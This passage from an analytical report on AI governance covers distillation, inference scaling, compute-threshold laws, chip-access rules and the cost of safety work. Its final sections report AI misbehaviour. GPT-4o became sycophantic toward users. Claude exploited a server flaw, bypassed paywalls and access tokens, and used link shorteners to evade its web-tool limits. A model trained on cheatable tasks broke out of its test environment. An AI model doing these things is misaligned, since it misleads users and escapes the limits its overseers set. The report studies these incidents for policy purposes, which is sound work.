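Composer also gave Cursor a way around its biggest disadvantage against Claude Code, which was having to buy tokens from Anthropic. If Cursor can run Composer as cheaply as Anthropic runs Claude, and programmers are as happy with it as with Claude, Cursor can match the allowance in Anthropic's $200 plan at about the same cost.

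Anthropic can't withdraw Composer from Cursor, and Moonshot can't in practice take back weights it has published. But if Moonshot kept its next model closed, Cursor would need another base model or the money to train one. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor reduces that risk, because SpaceX has the chips and its own Grok models.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade answers or write tasks for reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A rival that can buy a model's answers can distil it without having the weights. A company that sells a model's output is therefore also selling material for training competing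 models, even if its terms forbid that use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding and vision |
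| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |

Anthropic said the developers got around its ban on sales to China through companies that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, which came during MiniMax's campaign. Anthropic based its accusations on account data and, in some cases, on evidence from other companies, but did not publish the underlying records.

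Sixteen million exchanges is a lot for one customer, but they contain little text compared with pre-training data. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or 0.16% of a 10-trillion-token training set. At 10,000 tokens each, they would make up 1.6%. At that length, MiniMax's share would have cost $2.6 million at $20 per million output tokens, less than 2% of what it spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it could be a very cheap source of good examples for post-training. DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges, which probably contributed little unless it chose them very carefully.

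Some critics asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, as Fortune (2026) put it. Others accused Anthropic of a double standard, because it had trained its own models on copyrighted books without permission. Anthropic also had a political reason to emphasise distillation. It supports US limits on chip exports to China, and it argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the limits don't work, when much of that progress comes from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models.

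In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. It puts the amount taken since late 2024 at billions of tokens. That is again tiny beside a training set of trillions, so if distillation really is the core of the strategy, its value must come from the quality of the answers.

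Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of its own work on the model's architecture. 佘 (2026) supports this in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* by pointing out that K3.1 Pro improved again after American developers strengthened their defences against distillation. But a model can benefit from both a better architecture and distillation, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

If Chinese developers depended heavily on distillation, effective defences against it should make their models fall further behind. But Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. This is weak evidence that distillation matters less than the US agencies claim, because it compares only two models and outsiders don't know how well the defences work.

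### Does extra inference concentrate capability or spread it?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the answer depends on when developers use the extra inference. If they use it at deployment, the model thinks for longer each time a customer asks a question, and users pay for that inference every time. If they use it inside training to produce a better model, the developer pays once and the improvement becomes part of the weights.

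Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying inference by 10 improves a model about as much as multiplying pre-training by 5, so multiplying inference by 100 is worth about as much as multiplying pre-training by 25. But each answer then takes up to 100 times as much compute, so the same chips may answer as few as 1% as many questions. Epoch AI estimates that a rack running Kimi K2.6 produces 400,000 tokens a second, enough for 4,000 copies that each write 100 tokens a second. If every task takes 100 times as many tokens, those 4,000 copies do as much work as 40 did before.

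This table compares the two cases. Ord describes most of the effects of inference at deployment, and the first three effects of inference inside training follow from the same reasoning.

| | Extra inference at deployment | Extra inference inside training |
|---|---|---|
| Work that a given number of chips can do | Much less, because each task needs more inference | About as much as before, at a higher level of ability |
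| Advantage of rich users | They can buy better answers | Small, because everyone uses the same improved model |
| Value of stolen or published weights | Lower, because the holder must still pay for the inference | Higher, because the weights contain the improvement |
| What outsiders know about the best models | Customers can see what extra spending buys | Little, if the developer delays release |

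Ord's main example of inference inside training is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its model suggested moves, and a search program ran the model thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search results, and repeated the process many times. By the end, the model without search had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185, far above any human. Training had absorbed much of the benefit of inference, but extra inference at deployment still made a very large difference, so the two cases in Ord's argument can occur together.

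Ord wrote after reports that larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains, and he considered what would happen if pre-training stopped at about GPT-4's level. Stolen weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which is falling. Developers have since resumed larger runs, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, so a current model's weights are worth much more to a thief than in that scenario.

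Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of inference used during training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning. Moonshot paid for that training once, and anyone who downloads the weights benefits from it. Ord's prediction that open-weight models would become less attractive applies only if they need a lot of inference to perform well. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open-weight models in AISI's tests matched closed models from about four months earlier at a fraction of the cost.

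Even when a model needs a lot of inference, a thief or attacker may not need many answers. Ord's argument about stolen weights assumes that the thief wants to run the model at about its developer's scale. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, so a criminal who wanted one of them would need the weights but only a modest number of chips. High inference costs are a bigger obstacle for a rival who wants to offer a stolen model to millions of customers.

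The evidence supports Ord's prediction that rich users will get better answers, but their advantage may not last long. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could make good use of millions of tokens on hard problems, at up to $300 per attempt. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a $300 attempt will cost about $23 after one year and less than $2 after two, though rich users will probably be paying for something better by then.

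Li and Bye forecast at least tens of millions of agents on the most capable models, even after allowing for the computing power each one needs, so the number of copies has not fallen in the way Ord's deployment case might suggest. They forecast far more agents on cheaper models, so a company that chooses the best model can still run far fewer copies. Because most of the chips are in the United States, a Chinese developer with equally good weights could run far fewer copies than an American one.

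Ord also expected the use of inference during training to hide progress from the public, because a developer can keep improving a model for months before releasing it. Raschka measures the 93-day lag of open-weight models from the public release of Claude Fable 5.1, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic's staff had a model that good two months before the release, the best open-weight model is about five months behind what they were using.

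## Do laws based on training compute still reach the right systems?

Laws based on training compute still reach the largest new models, but they can miss a smaller one that becomes equally capable through longer reasoning, distillation or better software. The legal trigger is a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. This threshold is 10²⁵ in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. At 30% utilisation, the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra would pass the European threshold in less than two days and the California threshold in about 16. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model a year earlier, may not have reached the California threshold.

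### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator that wants to act before a model is released needs a measure that is available by then. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the best one. It roughly tracks a model's capabilities and risks, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the training run.

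A high threshold also exempts small firms. At the prices in the earlier H800 example, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million, and one of 10²⁶ costs about $225 million. Most start-ups and universities can't spend that much on a single run, so they know without any testing that the law doesn't apply to them.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use the threshold to pick out models for closer examination before deciding on safeguards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in roughly this way in 2023, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws later used the same number.

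### The rules at the end of 2026

| Law | Compute threshold | Company test for heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
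| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending on AI development | Bill, sent to House committees in July 2026 |

Under the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this category, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users.

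According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), bases a company's duties on both training compute and revenue. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and one that also has revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" with more duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the law's main requirements as disclosure, written plans for managing risk and reports of safety incidents.

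New York has moved towards the same approach. Its RAISE Act originally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version instead uses California's revenue test to identify large developers. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, give the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

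Federal politicians have tried to override these state laws in several ways. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't itself repeal a state law.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier models, but states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the bill's targets. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override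 state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### What counts towards the total

The AI Act counts all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning fits that description, both when the model generates attempts and when its weights are updated. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Neither mentions synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the computation used to generate it doesn't count.

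These differences can decide whether a law applies. The table uses the earlier model with 100 billion active parameters and adds invented amounts of reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing 4 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹² | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Updating the model on those attempts | 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
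| A 500-billion-parameter model writes 1.5 trillion tokens of training text | 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 10.7 × 10²⁴ |

The total is just above the EU threshold. Leaving either the attempts or the synthetic data out of the count would put the model below it. Generating the attempts accounts for only a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning here, even though it can take up most of the time.

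Work done on a model after its first release can also count toward the compute threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, notes that anything the original provider later does to a model is part of the same model's life cycle. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after customers start using it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways to estimate total compute, one based on the hardware and the length of the run, and the other on the model's architecture. These are similar to the two methods Epoch AI used to estimate training costs.

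Compute used to serve a model doesn't count under any of these laws. Serving 300 trillion tokens with the model in the table would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five times as many as its whole development, but its legal total would stay the same.

### How a capable system can stay below the threshold

Extra inference is the simplest way to improve a model without adding to its training compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 100 times as much inference improves a model about as much as using 25 times as much pre-training. For the model in the table, that would be like raising pre-training from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. On a task that suits long reasoning, it might match a model above the American threshold, even though its own legal total was barely a tenth of that threshold. Someone who wanted only one dangerous answer would care little about the extra cost per answer.

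Lawmakers could convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and limit the total, but there is no fixed conversion rate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses one rate for illustration and warns that it could change with the task. The same model would then be above the limit for mathematics and below it for writing letters, and its legal status would depend on how long each customer let it run.

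Better training methods have a similar effect, and GPT-5 may be a real example. Epoch AI's middle values for GPT-4.5, with 30% utilisation, imply that its training run took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took fewer. If GPT-5 took less than about 54% of GPT-4.5's total, OpenAI's most capable public model in August 2025 was below the threshold that California adopted the next month. OpenAI would probably still have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but the duties that apply to each frontier model would not have covered GPT-5.

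Distillation lets a developer benefit from a stronger model's training without adding that training's compute to its own total. Suppose a developer buys the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described, at 10,000 tokens each, from a model with 500 billion active parameters (an invented size). Writing the answers takes 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Even if the law counts all of them, they are only 1.6% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

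Thresholds also apply to each model separately, but customers buy products that may combine several. A company could build an agent from three specialised models that each took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but none of the three is a frontier model in California. All three are above the EU's threshold. Software can also add capability without any training, as better tools did in the SWE-agent experiment.

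### Who is responsible for a modified model?

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely becomes its provider under EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an open-weight model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the amount that makes a new model subject to the strictest rules. Even a company that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for its modification.

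This protects businesses that adapt a model for their own use. Cursor, for example, could do a lot of extra training on a Kimi model without taking on the duties of the company that made it. But three companies could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another, and nearly double the total without any of them crossing the threshold. The original provider's duties would not cover what the others had added.

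Compute is also a poor measure of how much danger a modification creates. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could take far less than 1% of the original compute, while teaching it better legal style could take more. Lowering the threshold would cover many more harmless modifications and still miss some of the worst ones.

The American texts are less clear about companies that modify an existing model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add the compute from the original training run to that of any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this means that a start-up that spends $1,000 on fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has made a frontier model. If the total includes only the developer's own compute, almost every company that modifies a model falls outside the definition. The first reading would burden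 start-ups less than it sounds, because the heavier duties apply only to large companies.

### Rules for the company instead of the model

A rule aimed at companies doesn't depend on how much capability a developer gets from each operation. It can also cover internal use and several models at once. The FRONTIER Act goes further in this direction than the state laws. A frontier developer is "large" if it has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending is "very large" and must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously. OpenAI would have qualified as "very large" on its 2025 figures alone, with $13.1 billion in revenue and about $15 billion in R&D.

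But a company enters these tiers only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the compute threshold still determines which companies are covered. An application company that buys all its tokens is not covered, however much it sells.

The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests also leave two gaps. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors but sold nothing would not count as large, because the bill requires revenue as well as spending. The second gap would appear if the strong version of the shift to serving came true, because the bill's definition of spending covers training, modification, security and evaluation, but not serving. A developer that stopped training new models could then drop out of the very large tier within three years while selling more tokens than ever. California law would still treat that company as a large frontier developer, because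 it has trained a frontier model and its revenue is above $500 million.

Revenue is a weak guide to danger. MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, so California's heavier duties would not have applied to it, whatever its models could do. And anyone can run a small company's open-weight model on a large scale. California's law also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that passes $500 million in February would not face the heavier duties until January, and three or four new models may appear before then. The FRONTIER Act would check its tiers every month.

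Lawmakers could count users instead. The AI Act already treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign that a model has a large effect on the market. Counting users suits harms that grow with use, such as bad advice or fraud. It works less well for a model that helps one person make a weapon, and not at all for a model that its developer uses only internally.

### Testing what a model can do

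Capability tests measure danger much more directly than training compute does. A law could impose duties for any model that reaches a certain score on a test of, say, finding and exploiting software flaws, whether the model is huge or small and distilled.

To find out whether the law applied, though, somebody would have to test every model, including thousands of harmless ones. The result would also come only after the developer had paid for training and perhaps begun to use the model internally. The score also depends on how hard the testers try. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that a model could pass as safe with 1 million tokens per attempt and fail with 50 million. The law would have to set a token budget, and falling prices would soon make a larger one affordable. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have a reason to test its model badly.

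Testing whole products would account for combined models and better software, but products change more often than models. The FRONTIER Act takes a step toward this approach by requiring developers to publish a new report when they substantially change how they deploy a frontier model, even if they haven't trained it further. Such changes would include releasing the model's weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment.

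### Regulating access to chips

Governments can also place duties on the companies that supply computing power. A cloud company knows who its large customers are and how many chips they rent, even if it can't see how they use the chips. These duties can therefore cover running models as well as training them.

The United States adopted such a rule in November 2026, for reasons of foreign policy more than AI safety. According to a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. (The bureau shares the abbreviation BIS with the bank mentioned earlier.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data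 centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

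The AI Act sets its threshold by total computation, whereas this rule limits computing speed. At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a year. A Chinese developer that rented just under the limit from one data centre would need about 17 months to reach the EU threshold and 14 years to reach the American one, which is too slow to train a frontier model on those chips.

The same capacity is much more useful for serving models. It equals about four of the GB200 racks in Epoch AI's example. Together they could generate roughly 145 billion tokens a day with Kimi K2.6. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion a day when Altman gave the figure behind Erdil's calculation. A company could therefore run a substantial service from one data centre without exceeding the limit.

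A customer might also rent from several data centres. The rule adds together sites that are "linked", meaning that they share work and data as a single system. Training one large model across several sites would normally require such links, but copies of a finished model can answer customers from separate sites without them. The rule is therefore a stronger obstacle to training than to serving.

Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence, and the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, so exporters must keep watching for this. But the exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the use, and a data centre or its customers may have reasons to hide that use.

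The location of a customer's headquarters would be the wrong test for a safety law, since a dangerous model can come from anywhere. A government could instead require cloud companies to report any customer that uses more than a certain amount of computing capacity. That rule would also cover banks and retailers that use large numbers of chips for ordinary work. It would miss developers that own their chips, such as Google, unless the law covered them separately.

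The November rule also repealed a January 2025 control on exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government had never enforced that control. The United States has therefore dropped its export threshold for training compute and adopted one for access to computing power.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued that it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because regulators can use both. A compute threshold quickly removes most models from consideration, and tests then show which of the rest need safeguards. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, made a similar argument to California's advisers on frontier AI. It called compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and recommended combining them with capability tests, exemptions and several levels of duties.

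This is a good defence against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If a model above 10²⁵ operations turns out to be unremarkable, the provider can contest its status, and the mistake has led only to some extra testing and paperwork. Such mistakes are becoming more common as computing gets cheaper. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

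The defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second test. Raising the threshold to spare ordinary models makes this worse, since better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A law can deal with both problems if it also lets the regulator cover individual models below the threshold. The European Commission can do this, but it must first notice the model, perhaps because of unusually strong public test results.

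The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. The official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute. The bill's emergency powers would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use, but only if it is a frontier model. The Secretary could not use those powers against a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

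## Where does safety effort go when the product is a running service?

Selling AI as a service creates safety work that grows with use, but developers publish too little about their budgets for outsiders to tell whether this work displaces research on rarer, larger risks. At least one of the safeguards involved has become cheap to run. Anthropic's filter against requests for help with weapons added 23.7% to computing costs in 2025, and its 2026 successor adds about 1%. Problems among ordinary users have clearly changed developers' priorities, most visibly at OpenAI after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. OpenAI reportedly never gave its long-term safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

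### Work per model and work per request

A developer does some safety work once for each model, so the cost of that work doesn't rise with the number of customers. Alignment training, a part of post-training, teaches the model to follow the developer's rules, and testers look for dangerous abilities before release. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside the model to find out why it behaves as it does.

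Other safety work goes on for as long as the model is in service. Classifiers, usually small models that recognise forbidden content, read customers' requests and the model's answers. Monitoring software looks for misuse spread over many requests, while staff check suspicious accounts and respond to incidents. The total is roughly

safety cost = cost per model × models released + cost per million tokens × millions of tokens served

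Suppose a developer spends $50 million on each of four models a year and $0.02 on safeguards for each million tokens. If it serves 1,000 trillion tokens in a year, the work on models costs $200 million and the safeguards cost $20 million. Unless safeguards become cheaper per token, tenfold annual growth in its token use, matching the growth in total use, would make them cost as much as the work on models after one year and ten times as much after two. This could happen even if safeguards remain the same share of the serving bill.

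Human review is harder to scale than software. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per record, human review would have taken about 380 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

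### What a classifier costs

Anthropic's best-documented safeguard is Constitutional Classifiers, which aim to stop jailbreaks, or prompts that get around a model's safety training. The company writes a "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden content, generates examples from it and trains classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found that the classifiers increased the computing needed for inference by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

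*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computing. While the model writes, a "probe" makes a simple calculation from numbers the model has already produced internally, which adds almost no computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a modified version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. For example, if the second stage takes 18% as much computing as serving the exchange, running it on only 5.5% of traffic adds about 1%.

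The table applies both versions to a hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on serving and earns $20 billion in revenue. It counts every extra refusal as a lost sale of average size.

| Yearly cost | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | $2.37 billion | $100 million |
| Revenue lost to refusals | $76 million | $10 million |
| Total | $2.45 billion | $110 million |
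| Gross margin after the extra computing (50% without it) | 38% | 49.5% |

A developer that gives up 12 percentage points of gross margin for safety is vulnerable to a rival that doesn't. If a safeguard lowers the margin by only half a point, competition is a weak reason to leave it out.

Refusals could cost more than the table shows, because a customer who meets several may leave. They matter especially for agents, which send many requests per task. If refusals were random, a 50-step task would have a 17% chance of at least one refusal at the old rate and 2.5% at the new one. But refusals probably fall mostly on people who work in chemistry or biology, so most customers rarely see one, while a few see many.

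The 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over an unprotected model, and it amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged in a month of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older system on production traffic and found a rate of 0.073%. On that basis, the new system refuses about a third fewer queries.

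The 1% figure also depends on the model being protected. Opus 4.0 was expensive to run, and the same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of a model that was a fifth as expensive to serve. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so safeguards against hacking or fraud cost extra.

The cheaper system seems to be at least as hard to defeat as the older one. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system. One weakness is too few for a precise comparison. If the cheaper system were no better than the older one, testers would have been expected to find about four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

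### Flattery as a product failure

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency known as sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began restoring the earlier version within days.

OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes. In reinforcement learning, it scores each answer on several measures, such as correctness and safety, and weights each measure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main measure, which had kept sycophancy in check.

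A small change in the weight given to user approval can reverse which answer the training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of 20%, the honest answer wins 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68. The two tie at a weight of one third.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before launch. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision,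 and said it would test for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a launch.

### Users in distress

OpenAI also said that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. In October, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the third is calculated the same way.

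| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, but even a tiny failure rate matters in a product of this size. If the model responded badly to 1% of the people in the second row, that would be 12,000 people a week.

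More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve the model's responses. OpenAI estimated that responses that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction of 39% to 52%. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer is.

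One of the new safeguards costs money each time OpenAI uses it. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently. In the earlier example, a reasoning model generated 17 times as many tokens as one that answered directly. The messages in the table make up at most 0.09% of the total, so sending only those to such a model would increase the total number of tokens generated by at most about 1.4%.

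But a detector for something this rare also flags many harmless messages. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If nine out of ten flagged messages were harmless, the extra cost would rise from 1.4% to about 14%. A detector that flags fewer messages would cost less but miss more people who need help.

### Advertising and agents

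Under a flat monthly fee, each extra message costs OpenAI money, but with advertising, a longer conversation can bring in more revenue. Advertising therefore gives the company a reason to build a model that people enjoy talking to, which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that advertisers would not influence answers and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Keeping the second promise depends on the same imperfect detection of distress.

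The pressure from advertising is probably still small. At the August 2026 rate of $1 billion a year, advertising brought in at most about $1.25 a year per weekly user. The pressure would be larger if ad revenue reached $15 billion a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

Agents create a different problem because they act on other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During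 Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases came from Anthropic's tests and its own use, so they don't show how often customers' agents do the same. But customers pay for agents partly because the agents keep trying when blocked, and that persistence can also lead an agent to try to get around a barrier it should respect. Cutting off web access makes tests safer but less like the service customers use.

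Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 tasks that it could complete by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, which Anthropic's ordinary models did not do to the same degree. The company had been creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April 2026, it stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Filtering each request can block some harmful actions, but it can't fix flawed training.

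### Who is responsible?

Suppose a start-up sells a counselling app that uses a frontier developer's model through a cloud company. The start-up writes the app's instructions and may know a user's age. The cloud company runs the model and knows who pays the bill. The developer knows the model's weaknesses best but may never see the conversation. If the app gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, each company had some chance to prevent it but had only part of the relevant information.

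Contracts usually shift responsibility towards the company closest to the user. Developers' standard business terms typically require customers to follow a usage policy, make them responsible for their own products and cap the developer's liability. These terms help determine which company pays, but they don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them.

The law divides responsibility partly by type of harm. California's SB 53 puts duties on the frontier developer because it deals with catastrophic risks. Another California law, SB 243, applies to any company that offers a companion chatbot to the public. The company must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, even if it bought the model from someone else. Under the EU's AI Act, a model's provider must give technical information to companies that build on it, while a company that builds a chatbot must make sure people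 know they are talking to a machine.

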